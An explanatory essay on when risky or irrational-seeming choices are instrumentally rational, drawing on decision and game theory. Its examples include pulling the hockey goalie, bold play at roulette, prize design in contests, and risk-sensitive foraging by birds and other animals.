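# When Risky or Irrational-Seeming Choices Serve an Agent's Goals

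## What makes a choice instrumentally rational

A choice can look reckless or irrational and still be the best available way to get what the chooser wants. Examples occur in sport, cards and business. Economists and philosophers study such choices using decision theory, which covers how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen, and game theory, which covers choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

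An ice hockey team that is losing late in a game sometimes replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, leaving its net empty. Boston Bruins coach Art Ross tried this in 1931, when his team was down 1–0 with a minute left, and it failed. Asness and Brown (2018) nonetheless judged the move sound in *Pulling the Goalie* and thought that coaches often make it too late, according to the Chicago Booth article *Why We Avoid 'Sudden Death' Situations*.

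A poker player holds cards that will lose if anyone asks to see them, and she bets on them anyway.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer haggling over a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he tells the seller about it. The buyer has given up his freedom to compromise, so the seller can now either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

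If risky or irrational-seeming choices make sense, it is because they are instrumentally rational, meaning that they best serve the agent's ends, whatever those ends are. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a smoker who has decided to quit. It would be rational for him to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to take no step towards quitting.

The standard does not assess the end itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that a certain button will start one. His intention to press it fits his end. Philosophers who think that reasons come from what is independently valuable deny that he ought to press it, and they can consistently do so while accepting that his intention is instrumentally rational.

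The same entry describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle of petrol that she believes is gin. Her intention fits her beliefs, but carrying it out would defeat her purpose. Theories differ on whether what she has reason to do depends on the facts, her beliefs or her evidence. The facts are a poor guide for judging choices under risk because they include the outcome, so every losing bet would count as a mistake and every winning lottery ticket as a wise purchase. Such choices should instead be judged by what the chooser could reasonably have believed at the time.

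### Expected value and expected utility

Most real means to an end only have some chance of working, so comparing them calls for a way to weigh chances. Expected value is the average of a countable result, such as money or goals, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Expected utility is the same average taken over how much each outcome matters to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes the expected utility of an act A as

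EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o.

The option with the higher expected value can have the lower expected utility. Suppose a traveller has $60 and needs $100 for the last bus home. A stranger offers to take her $60 and flip a fair coin, paying her $100 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The bet has an expected value of $50, so she would lose $10 on average. But if she cares only about getting home tonight, any sum below $100 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1. Keeping the $60 has an expected utility of 0 and the bet has one of 0.5, so she should take the bet. The right choice depends on her ends, and if $60 would also buy a tolerable night in a hostel, which she rates at 0.6, she should keep the money.

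Maximizing expected utility can also mean refusing a bet that is favorable on average. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli described a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thought that buying it for 9,000 was sensible for a rich man and foolish for a pauper. Each extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many. If utility is, for illustration, the square root of wealth, a man whose whole fortune is 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 95 if he keeps it and an expected utility of about 71 if he buys the ticket. A man with 109,000 ducats has a utility of about 330.2 if he keeps his money and an expected utility of about 331.3 if he buys, so he should buy.

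The rational choice can depend on how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another, not just on the order in which they rank them. The same encyclopedia entry describes a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain and likes being dry and unencumbered best, dry with an umbrella next, and wet least. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4.

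Decision theorists measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by asking about gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her preference scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

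Because utilities in this method only record what the agent prefers, some utility function will fit almost any single choice. The theory mainly constrains how several choices fit together. Someone who swaps A for B, then B for C, and then pays a dollar to swap C for A ends up with what she started with and a dollar less, which is a failure by her own standards, whatever A, B and C are.

Expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four problems for it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot readily be compared, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Risk aversion bears most directly on choices that look reckless, because some critics of the theory think a reasonable person may care about the spread of possible results as well as their average utility.

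### Choices that depend on other people

A coin does not care how anyone bets on it, whereas a poker opponent does. Game theorists have a small vocabulary for the difference.

A best response is the choice that gets a player the best outcome, given what the others do. In rock-paper-scissors, whether paper is a good move depends on what the opponent plays. It is the best response to someone who always plays rock, but it loses to someone who always plays scissors.

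An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. *Game Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, says that in equilibrium each player does what is optimal given what she believes about the others, and her beliefs are correct. If everyone else drives on the left, each driver's best response is to drive on the left too. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes soldiers who each reason that staying to fight will hardly affect the battle and may well get them killed. When every soldier expects the others to reason this way, they all run before the enemy has engaged.

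A mixed strategy is a plan that picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Playing rock, paper and scissors with a probability of one third each is the standard example. No opponent can win more than they lose on average against a player who does this.

The last distinction is between judging a choice ex ante, before the uncertainty or the other side's move is resolved, and judging it ex post, afterwards. Someone who pays $1 for a coin toss that returns $3 on heads has made a good bet ex ante, because the toss is worth $1.50 on average. If the coin lands tails, she is a dollar poorer ex post, but she still made a good bet.

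### Why a sensible choice can look irrational

The hockey coach who leaves the net empty is maximising expected utility over results. An empty net makes the losing team more likely to concede again, and on some assumptions it lowers the team's expected goal difference. But losing 2–0 usually leaves a team no worse off in the standings than losing 1–0, while an equaliser is worth a great deal. The choice seems irrational to the onlooker because he is averaging goals. The same reasoning applies to the traveller at the bus station.

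In poker, opponents react to a player's whole pattern of play. A player who bets only on strong hands teaches attentive opponents to fold whenever she bets, so her strong hands earn very little. Occasionally bluffing, or betting on a worthless hand, keeps them calling. A failed bluff can look like wasted money when judged alone, but the possibility of bluffing earned her more on other hands. Bluffing is also consistent with maximising expected utility. In an equilibrium, it is part of a mixed strategy that is a best response to the opponents' play, and each bluff does at least as well on average as giving up the hand, so the player never has to act against her interest to maintain the pattern.

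Other choices look poor because part of their return is information. Suppose a visitor will spend ten evenings in a town. She knows one restaurant, which she rates at 6 out of 10. Another has an even chance of being a 9 or a 2, an average of 5.5. For a single dinner she should choose the restaurant she knows. With ten, she should try the new one first, because she can keep going there if it is good and return to the old one if it is not. She can then expect 5.5 on the first evening and an average of 7.5 on each of the other nine, for a total of 73, compared with 60 if she always eats at the old one. Expected utility again gives the right answer, so long as the calculation includes the later evenings.

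Real disagreement begins when other people react to someone's dispositions, which are settled tendencies to act in a certain way in a certain situation. Schelling describes a man who knocks at a door and says that he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because he looks like someone who would do it. Suppose that he can look this way only if he really is disposed to stab himself, and that the householder still refuses. Carrying out the threat would now injure him without getting him the money.

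The house buyer escapes this difficulty because his bet changes what he stands to lose. At a price of $17,000 he would pay $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so walking away is his best response. The man on the porch has no such contract. If it was best for him ex ante to be disposed to carry out the threat, there are opposing views about whether carrying it out ex post is rational. One is that it is rational because the act belongs to the plan that served him best. The other is that he had a useful disposition to do something irrational.

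The expected utility formula does not settle this, because its users disagree about which probabilities to put into it. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, illustrates a closely related disagreement. A predictor who is right 90% of the time offers a closed box and an open box holding $1,000. She has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. If utility equals money, taking one box is then worth $900,000 on average, and taking both is worth $101,000. Causal decision theory favors taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box and the open box adds $1,000 either way. Here too, someone disposed to take one box tends to do better, although departing from that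 disposition looks more profitable once the predictor has acted.

In *Rule Rationality*, the economists Heller and Winter (2015) model players who follow one rule of thumb across several different games when an opponent may observe that they do. Work of this kind can establish that a disposition to follow a rule benefits players, but more modelling of the benefits will not settle whether it is rational to follow the rule on an occasion when doing so hurts them.

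### Good outcomes and convenient excuses

Ross's failure in 1931 is little or no evidence that he was wrong to empty his net. People find this hard to accept in particular cases even when they accept it in general. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

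Twenty students is a very small sample, and each saw both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They found larger differences, of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said outcomes should not count rated the successful decisions higher.

Outcomes are still sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, when the person judging the choice has no better way to find out, and that a run of similar results can correct a mistaken estimate of the odds. A single win or loss does neither if the odds were known beforehand.

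The opposite error is to excuse every seemingly irrational choice as a means to some goal. A coach who removes his goalkeeper in the first minute can claim that only winning matters. A card player who has bet wildly all evening can say he was making himself unpredictable, and a man who lost his temper can say he was protecting his reputation. Any of these claims might be true. Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using such a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident.

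So each excuse needs a test that it could fail. The coach's decision to pull the goalkeeper makes sense only if it raises the chance of a good result at that stage of the game, which is very hard to believe early in a level game. The card player's wild style makes sense only if opponents notice it and then call his strong hands often enough to repay his losses on weak ones. Anger can protect a reputation only if someone who will matter later hears of it and behaves differently as a result. Experimenting to gain information makes sense only if the chooser has a later decision that the information could change, so the visitor has no such reason to try the other restaurant on her last evening in town.

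## Bad bets that raise the chance of winning

A hockey team that needs an equaliser and a traveller who needs the full bus fare both have a threshold goal, meaning that it matters whether they reach it but not by how much they miss or exceed it. A short formula shows when a bet that loses on average is the best way to reach such a goal.

Suppose the final margin X follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. The standard deviation measures how widely the results are spread. If the agent succeeds when X is greater than d, then

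P(X > d) = Φ((m − d)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

A larger s moves the fraction towards zero and the chance of success towards 50%. When m is below d, the fraction is negative and the chance is below 50%, so more spread helps an agent that expects to fall short. When m is above d, more spread lowers the chance.

Suppose d = 0 and a team is likely to lose. If it plays carefully, its margin has a mean of −2 and a spread of 2, and it wins about 16% of the time. If it plays recklessly, the mean is −3 and the spread is 6, and it wins about 31% of the time. The reckless plan is a goal worse on average but nearly twice as likely to win. With a spread of 6, it would give the team a better chance of winning than the careful plan at any mean above −6.

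The favourite should do the opposite and keep the spread small. A careful plan with a mean margin of +2 goals and a spread of 2 wins 84% of the time, while an open plan with a mean of +3 and a spread of 6 wins only 69%. The smaller spread is worth the one-goal drop in expected margin.

This result can fail when outcomes don't follow a bell curve. Suppose a team two points down can take a gamble with a 99% chance of gaining one point and a 1% chance of losing a hundred. The gamble is high-variance, meaning its results are widely spread, but it is useless to the team because neither outcome gets it past the threshold for winning. The best option is the one most likely to clear the threshold, and sometimes that is the cautious one. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) gives the example of a tied baseball game in the bottom of the ninth inning.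 The home team needs only one run to win, so it should maximise its chance of scoring at least once, even if another approach would bring in more runs on average.

### Bold play in an unfair casino

A gambler has $500 and needs $1,000 by morning. Her only option is an American roulette wheel, where a bet on red doubles her stake with probability 18/38 and otherwise loses it. If she stakes everything on one spin, she succeeds 47.4% of the time. If she bets a fixed smaller amount until she has either $1,000 or nothing, her chance is

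1/(1 + (10/9)ⁿ),

where n is the number of stakes in her $500 and 10/9 is the ratio of her chance of losing a spin to her chance of winning it.

| Stake per spin | Chance of reaching $1,000 | Average total staked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 47.4% | $500 | $26 |
| $100 | 37.1% | about $2,450 | $129 |
| $10 | 0.5% | about $9,400 | $495 |

On average, the gambler loses one nineteenth of every dollar she stakes on the wheel. She always finishes with $1,000 or nothing, so her chance of success is her average final sum divided by $1,000. That chance is higher when she stakes less in total. Small bets lower it, even though they feel safer, because she ends up staking the same money many times.

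Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the general theory in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). They proved that in an unfavourable game of this kind no strategy beats bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. A gambler with $300 who wants $1,000 would stake it all, and if she won she would stake $400 of her $600. This gives her about a 27% chance of reaching her target.

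If the odds were reversed and she won 20 spins in 38, she should bet small. Betting $10 at a time would then reach her goal 99.5% of the time, while the single large bet would reach it only 52.6% of the time. The casino has these reversed odds, which is why it willingly takes small bets all night.

### When to pull the goalkeeper

A hockey coach has to decide whether and when to gamble. Asness and Brown modeled this decision using data from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season. The model's five inputs are the goal difference, the time left, and a team's chance of scoring in three situations (both goalkeepers on the ice, its own net empty, or the other team's net empty).

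In a hockey game divided into ten-second intervals, each team scores in 0.65% of intervals when both goalkeepers are on the ice. A team that replaces its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker scores in 1.18% of intervals, and its opponents score in 2.58%. The team with the empty net therefore concedes an average of 0.014 more goals than it scores per interval.

The model, though, measures success in standings points, not goals. A win earns two points, an overtime loss earns one, and a loss in regular time earns none. If each team is equally likely to win in overtime, a tie at the end of regular time is worth 1.5 points on average.

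Asness and Brown start at the final whistle and work backwards, a method known as dynamic programming. Let V(S, t) be the expected points of a team with goal difference S and t seconds left, if it makes the best choice from then on. At t = 0, V is 0 for a team that is behind, 1.5 for one that is level and 2 for one that is ahead. Before that, V is the larger of these two values:

Keep = 0.9870 V(S, t−10) + 0.0065 V(S+1, t−10) + 0.0065 V(S−1, t−10)

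Pull = 0.9624 V(S, t−10) + 0.0118 V(S+1, t−10) + 0.0258 V(S−1, t−10)

When a team is one goal behind with ten seconds left, keeping the goalkeeper is worth 0.0065 × 1.5, or about 0.010 points, and pulling him is worth 0.0118 × 1.5, or about 0.018. The calculation for twenty seconds left uses those results, and there pulling him is worth 0.035 points and waiting another ten seconds is worth 0.027. The same method is repeated for earlier and earlier times in the game.

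Pulling the goalkeeper adds 0.53 percentage points to a team's chance of scoring in an interval and 1.93 to its opponents' chance. It is therefore worth doing when scoring would gain the team more than 3.6 times as many expected points as conceding would lose. Near the end of the game, a team trailing by one goal has few expected points left to lose. Early in the game, it still has a good chance of recovering with its goalkeeper on the ice, so conceding a second goal would lose it more.

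A team one goal down does better by pulling its goalkeeper once 5:40 remains. The advantage over never pulling is largest with 4:20 left, at just over 0.08 points. If the team keeps its goalkeeper at that point, it and its opponents each have a 14% chance of scoring the next goal before time runs out. With an empty net, the team's chance rises to about 20% and its opponents' to about 43%. Pulling the goalkeeper therefore worsens the team's expected goal difference by nearly a quarter of a goal by the time someone scores or the game ends, but makes the team about 40% more likely to equalise.

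A team two goals down should pull its goalkeeper with 11:40 left. If it scores, it should send him back until 5:40 remains, then pull him again if it is still behind. A team three goals down should pull with 17:50 left, and a team down by five can pull at any point, although Asness and Brown admit that such cases stretch their assumptions. They put the total benefit at 1.76 points over an 82-game season, which is more than the gap between 24 of the 30 teams and a neighbour in the 2015–16 standings.

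These times depend heavily on the scoring rates. If the sixth attacker raised a team's chance of scoring to only 0.88% per interval, the best time when trailing by one goal would fall to about 2:30. The traditional final minute would be about right only if the chance were nearly 40% below their estimate.

The later version of their paper uses different rates. Zaman and Tan's *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play* reports them as 1.97% for the team with the empty net and 4.3% for its opponents, with best times to pull the goalie of 6:10 when one goal down and 13:00 when two down. The gamble should start earlier than in the March 2018 draft, even though the empty net is more dangerous, because each extra goal the team scores now comes with about 2.8 extra goals against, down from 3.6.

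Zaman and Tan also take account of where the puck is. They assume that a team restarting play near the opposing goal cannot concede for ten seconds, and that a coach who wants his goalkeeper back must wait a minute for the next stoppage. A team one goal down should then pull its goalkeeper with 9:10 left if play restarts at the attacking end, with 5:30 left if it restarts in the middle, and with ten seconds left if it restarts near the team's own net. The last figure is best read as advice to wait until the puck has moved away, since a short delay does little harm and an empty net is most dangerous when the puck is near it.

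Other researchers have recommended pulling the goalie later. Asness and Brown list several studies that recommend doing so with roughly two to four minutes left when a team is down by one goal, many of them based on data from an era with more scoring. When they put one study's scoring rates into their own model, they got nearly the same times as its author. In a simulation by Beaudoin and Swartz, the best time for a visiting team was with about three minutes left, partly because the opponent may take a penalty while the team waits, giving it a better chance to attack. The recommended times differ by several minutes, but all are earlier than coaches traditionally chose.

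### What NHL coaches do now

Coaches have moved towards this advice but have not come very close to it. The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* cites data analyst Meghan Hall's finding that the average pull came with 1:13 left in 2013–14 and 1:37 left in the season to March 2021, after peaking at 1:46 in 2019–20. Press reports from autumn 2018 gave earlier times for one-goal deficits, with TSN (2018) reporting about two minutes left and iNFOnews' *NHL teams are pulling the goalie earlier* reporting often about three. Both reports covered the first weeks of a season, so Hall's averages are the better guide.

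Hall also found that teams trailing by one goal with an empty net tied the game 13.5% of the time in 2013–14 and 18.1% in 2021. For the average pull times in those years, the scoring rates in the later version of Asness and Brown's paper imply roughly 12% and 15%, while those in the draft imply only 8% and 10%. The later rates seem more accurate, although coaches who wait for a good moment to pull would do better than either set of rates predicts.

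More recently, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Protecting leads difficult due to players' skill level, earlier goalie pulls* that analytics had led teams to pull their goalies earlier than they used to. Lambert, a former NHL assistant coach, said the numbers support pulling with 2:30 left when one goal down and with 4:00 to 4:30 left when two down. These times are his view of what is justified, not measured averages, and they are still much later than with 6:10 and 13:00 left. According to NHL.com's *Multigoal comebacks, 6-on-5 scoring on rise this season*, teams had scored 60 goals with six skaters against five by late November 2026, the second most at that stage of any season since 2009–10. Teams would be expected to score more of these goals if they played with an empty net for longer, but the total does not show how many games they saved.

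A single team's results are a poor test of whether pulling the goalkeeper works. Newland (2026), in *Yes, The Blue Jackets Should Keep Pulling Their Goalie*, defended the Columbus Blue Jackets against fans who had watched the team pull its goalkeeper 18 times, score twice and concede ten times. At Asness and Brown's scoring rates, a team should score about 31% of the goals that occur while its net is empty. An average team would therefore score two or fewer of twelve goals about 22% of the time, so the Blue Jackets' bad luck was not especially rare.

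### When the rival can respond

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023), named after a long, desperate throw in American football, studies a race in which both sides can gamble. At each moment, a contestant can drop out or pay a running cost and choose between a safe and a risky action. The safe action brings steady progress at a rate of 1, while the risky one brings average progress of 1 + π, with a spread of σ. Whoever is ahead wins the prize at a constant rate λ per unit of time.

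In equilibrium, the follower takes the risky action for as long as he stays in the race, however low its average return. If he played safe, the leader could play safe too, and the follower would keep spending resources without ever closing the gap. A worse gamble makes him give up sooner, and without the risky action he would quit as soon as he fell behind.

The leader's choice depends on how good the gamble is:

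- If its return is low (π is zero or less), the leader always plays safe.
- If its return is high, both contestants gamble throughout, because it is a good investment even for someone with a lead to protect.
- If its return is in between, the leader plays safe while the race is close and gambles when the follower is about to give up. A little more progress would end the contest, and with such a large lead he can afford a setback.

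The return counts as high when π/σ is at least ½√(r + λ) × f(φ). Here r is the rate at which the contestants discount the future, φ is the prize multiplied by λ and divided by the running cost, and f rises from 0 to 1 as φ grows. If r + λ = 1 and φ = 2, the gamble's average advantage must be at least about 0.34 times its spread for the leader to take it at every stage.

The rule that leaders should avoid risk has an exception when a bigger lead would make the rival quit. This exception does not apply to hockey, because a trailing team cannot quit early. A hockey game also has a fixed end, unlike Liu's race. Liu has shown that these equilibria are unique only within a family he calls well-behaved.

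Liu also assumes that the two contestants' luck is independent. When it isn't, the leader can protect the lead by copying the opponent. A sailing boat that stays close to the one behind it will meet much the same wind, so a lucky gust helps both. If each boat's result has standard deviation s and the correlation between the results is ρ, the gap between them has standard deviation s√(2(1 − ρ)), which approaches zero as ρ approaches 1. The boat behind benefits from a more variable gap, so it should look for different wind.

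NHL teams become more cautious when they lead. HockeyBuzz's *Playing to Win or Playing Not to Lose?* (2026) examines how much teams used their three top-scoring forwards at five-on-five in 2,567 games over two seasons. These players were on the ice 30.2% of the time when their team trailed by one or two goals and 28.7% when it led by one or two, and all 32 teams used them less when leading. The teams that rested them most also held their leads best. But a team with good reserves can more easily rest its stars and would be good at holding leads anyway, so the correlation is weak evidence that resting them works. Lambert warns that players told to avoid risk often stop skating and let the other side attack. In the formula, a smaller s helps a leader only if m does not fall too far with it.

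### How prizes change the amount of risk

Prizes often determine the threshold in a contest, so whoever sets them also influences how much risk the contestants take. In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, Nutz and Zhang (2021) model players who each watch a private, randomly moving balance and decide when to stop. Players whose balance hits zero are out, and the others are ranked by their balances when they stopped. Nutz and Zhang prove that more unequal prizes lead to a riskier spread of results.

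The effect can be large. Suppose ten players start with $100 each and their gambles are fair, so the average final balance is $100 whatever they do. If only the winner gets a prize, Nutz and Zhang's formulas imply that the median player finishes with about $2 and the winner averages about $526. If everyone except the last-placed player gets the same prize, the median player finishes with about $111, which is also the maximum. The results differ because a modest profit is nearly worthless to a player who must beat nine others, but useful to one who only needs to avoid coming last.

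Whether the organiser should mind these bets depends on what she wants. Someone running a design competition will use only the best entry, and Nutz and Zhang show that she always does best by giving the whole prize to the winner. An investment firm, however, depends on the results of all its managers. Nutz and Zhang report an earlier finding by Seel and Strack that when gambles lose even slightly on average, paying only the winner can cause large losses for the typical manager, because he keeps gambling for so long.

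Those players choose only how much to gamble. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) also lets players improve their results at a cost, and for a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes make output both higher on average and riskier. In other models with effort costs, steep prizes discourage people and reduce effort. The theory therefore supports the claim that unequal prizes encourage risk better than it supports any general claim about their effect on average performance.

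### Evidence from funds and weightlifting

Mutual funds seem a natural place to test these ideas, because investors put a lot of money into the funds at the top of the annual rankings. This gives a manager who is behind in June a reason to gamble and one who is ahead a reason to protect the lead. In *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), Brown, Harlow and Starks examined 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that funds with poor mid-year results increased their volatility in the rest of the year by more than the mid-year winners did.

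Busse challenged this in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001). Brown and his colleagues had estimated volatility from monthly returns, which give only a few observations for each part of a year. Busse used daily returns and found no such shift. He traced the earlier result to correlations between consecutive daily returns, which bias volatility estimates based on monthly data. His criticism is serious because the original finding was entirely about changes in volatility.

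Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele suggested in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking* (2009) that managers respond to two opposing incentives. Managers who were behind took more risk than the leaders when bonuses and new money mattered most, but less when they worried more about losing their jobs. If that is right, a study that pools all years could easily find no effect of position on risk, even though managers respond to their position every year.

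Weightlifting gives a cleaner measure of risk because lifters must announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can separate what lifters tried from how well they did. Genakos and Pagliero studied this in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012). They found that lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those at the top and those far down the ranking took less. The behavior of the leaders and their nearest rivals fits the theory well. The caution of the lowest-ranked lifters is also consistent with it, since a heavier attempt does little for someone who has almost no chance of a medal and may care about finishing 12th instead of 15th. Lifters near the top also performed worse than expected, so rank can affect how well a person carries out a choice as well as which choice he makes.

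### Whether coaches are wrong to wait

It is strange that professionals with so much at stake have been slow to pull the goalkeeper early if doing so is such a good idea. One explanation is that the models leave out things coaches can see. Mike Sullivan, then coach of the Pittsburgh Penguins, told iNFOnews that the perfect time is hard to quantify because so many variables are involved. He has a point, since Asness and Brown's times are for average teams in average situations, and Zaman and Tan found that the position of the puck can matter a lot. But this is a reason to vary the timing around a sensible average, and it does not explain why the average itself was so late.

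Mike Yeo, then coach of the St. Louis Blues, gave a different reason for caution. He said that even with an extra attacker, "the odds are still against you." That is true, but the odds are against a trailing team whatever it does, so the coach needs to compare the team's chances of equalising with and without the goalkeeper on the ice.

A better defence of the coaches is that waiting serves their own interests. Asness and Brown point out that a coach's rewards depend on whether he looks like a good coach, which is not quite the same as winning. If he pulls his goalie with ten minutes left and loses 5–0, people blame him. If he waits until the last minute and loses 2–1, they say that his team played hard and was unlucky.

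By the model's numbers, a little blame is enough to change the coach's decision. With 4:20 left, pulling the goalkeeper raises the chance of scoring next by about 5 percentage points but brings a 43% chance of conceding into the empty net. Suppose the coach takes blame only for goals into an empty net. If one such goal hurts him even an eighth as much as an equaliser helps him, he does better by keeping his goalkeeper on the ice. He may be acting rationally for his own ends even though his club loses points. The club could change that by judging him on the decision and promising not to punish him for the score.

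Other explanations treat the delay in pulling the goalie as a mistake. Asness and Brown compare it to investors' reluctance to sell a losing stock, since a team that concedes a goal into an empty net has almost certainly lost. Chicago Booth describes a more general tendency to avoid risking immediate failure, even when taking the risk would improve the odds of success.

The gradual move towards pulling goalies earlier is consistent with both explanations. Coaches may have learned from the data that they were waiting too long, or they may have been protecting their reputations and begun pulling earlier once the practice became normal and drew less blame. Comparing coaches with secure jobs to coaches close to dismissal, in similar games, would be more telling. If fear of blame is the main cause, the secure coaches should pull their goalies sooner.

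## Risk-taking below a survival threshold

A small bird cannot feed during a winter night, so it must store enough energy by dusk to last until morning. Like the trailing hockey team, it has a threshold goal, because falling slightly short is as fatal as falling far short.

In 1981 the biologist David Stephens worked out how such a bird should choose between two food sources with the same average yield, one steady and one variable. If the average yield will get it through the night, it should take the steady source, because bad luck with the variable one could kill it. If the average yield is too low, it will die if it takes the steady source, so it should take the variable one, which might yield enough. Biologists call this the energy budget rule. It follows from the same bell-curve formula as the hockey team's gamble, with stored energy in place of the goal margin. The bird doesn't have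 to calculate anything, since natural selection could favour the behaviour because birds that chose this way survived more often.

### The junco experiments

Thomas Caraco and two colleagues reported the first direct test in 1980, in yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American songbirds. The juncos preferred a steady amount of food when they were getting enough energy and a variable amount when they were not.

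Caraco then tested four birds of a related species in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (1981). A junco in his aviary needed about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight constant. After eating freely for the first 90 minutes of the day, it still needed about 602. Caraco then withheld food for one, two or four hours before feeding the bird at a controlled rate.

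In each test the bird first learned what two feeding stations offered, then chose between them 25 times. One station always gave the same number of seeds, say two. The other was equally likely to give either of two numbers, say none or four. Caraco recorded a preference if the bird chose the same station at least 18 times.

| Seeds the bird could expect by dusk (602 needed) | Tests | Preferred steady food | Preferred variable food | No clear preference |
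|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| 585 | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| 270 | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The design had a flaw because the variable station varied in delay as well as amount. To keep each bird on its assigned budget, Caraco made it wait longer after a large reward than after a small one. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) point this out in *Risky Theories*, and their review of 59 studies found that animals consistently prefer variable delays. That preference can't easily explain why the same birds chose the steady station when they were well fed. But the waiting times also meant that a bird took in the same energy per hour at either station, so choosing the variable one could not have helped it survive the night. If the rule explains the juncos' choices, they were following a tendency that helps them survive in the wild.

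Caraco and colleagues removed the flaw in 1990 by changing the temperature instead of the feeding rate. Yellow-eyed juncos could choose between a station that always gave four seeds and one that gave either one or seven with equal probability. They preferred the variable station at 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm, and the steady one at 19°C.

### Far from the threshold

The original rule identifies the better food source but not how much better it is. *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) showed that the difference is large only near the threshold. Suppose a bird needs 100 units of energy by dusk, and the variable source's yield has a standard deviation of 33 units. If the bird expects 110 units, the steady source guarantees survival and the variable one cuts its chance to 62%. If it expects 150, the variable source still gives it a 94% chance,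 and at 230 it is almost certain to survive either way. If it expects only 90, it cannot survive on the steady source, but the variable one gives it a 38% chance. At 50, that chance falls to 6%.

Some biologists summarise this correction as a return to indifference at both extremes. Lim and colleagues predict more loosely that an animal far from the threshold could have any preference, because a wrong choice there does it almost no harm and natural selection therefore has little effect.

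Some models add a second threshold. A bird that is safe for the night but slightly short of the energy it needs to breed should gamble, even though its energy budget is positive. A bird that could starve before dusk may have to play safe, even though its budget is negative. Both additions make biological sense, but they make the rule harder to refute, because a researcher can explain an awkward result by adding a threshold after seeing it.

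### Mice, ants and lizards

Results in other species are mixed. Of 35 studies that manipulated animals' energy budgets, Lim and colleagues count 10 that support the rule.

In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* (2011), Leblond, Fan and colleagues offered mice two levers with the same average payoff. One always gave a small drop of sugar solution. At the highest level of risk, the other gave eight times as much on one press in eight. Mice with free access to food and water used both levers equally, but hungry or thirsty mice preferred the safe one. Leblond and colleagues conclude that this falsifies the energy budget rule, provided that deprivation counts as a negative energy budget. That condition is doubtful, because a hungry mouse may still get enough from the safe lever to survive, in which case it should choose that lever.

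A recent rat experiment has much the same problem. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025) found that four rats avoided variable food when food was plentiful and were indifferent when it was scarcer. But they gave the rats extra food outside the task to maintain their weight, so the rats were never close to starving.

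The rule predicted lizards' choices better. In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, Banerjee and Thaker (2025) let 46 lizards choose between a dish with two mealworms and one with either none or four. Well-fed lizards chose the steady dish 9.9 times on average and the variable one 7.3 times. Lizards that had gone 48 hours without food averaged 10 choices of the variable dish and 7.5 of the steady one.

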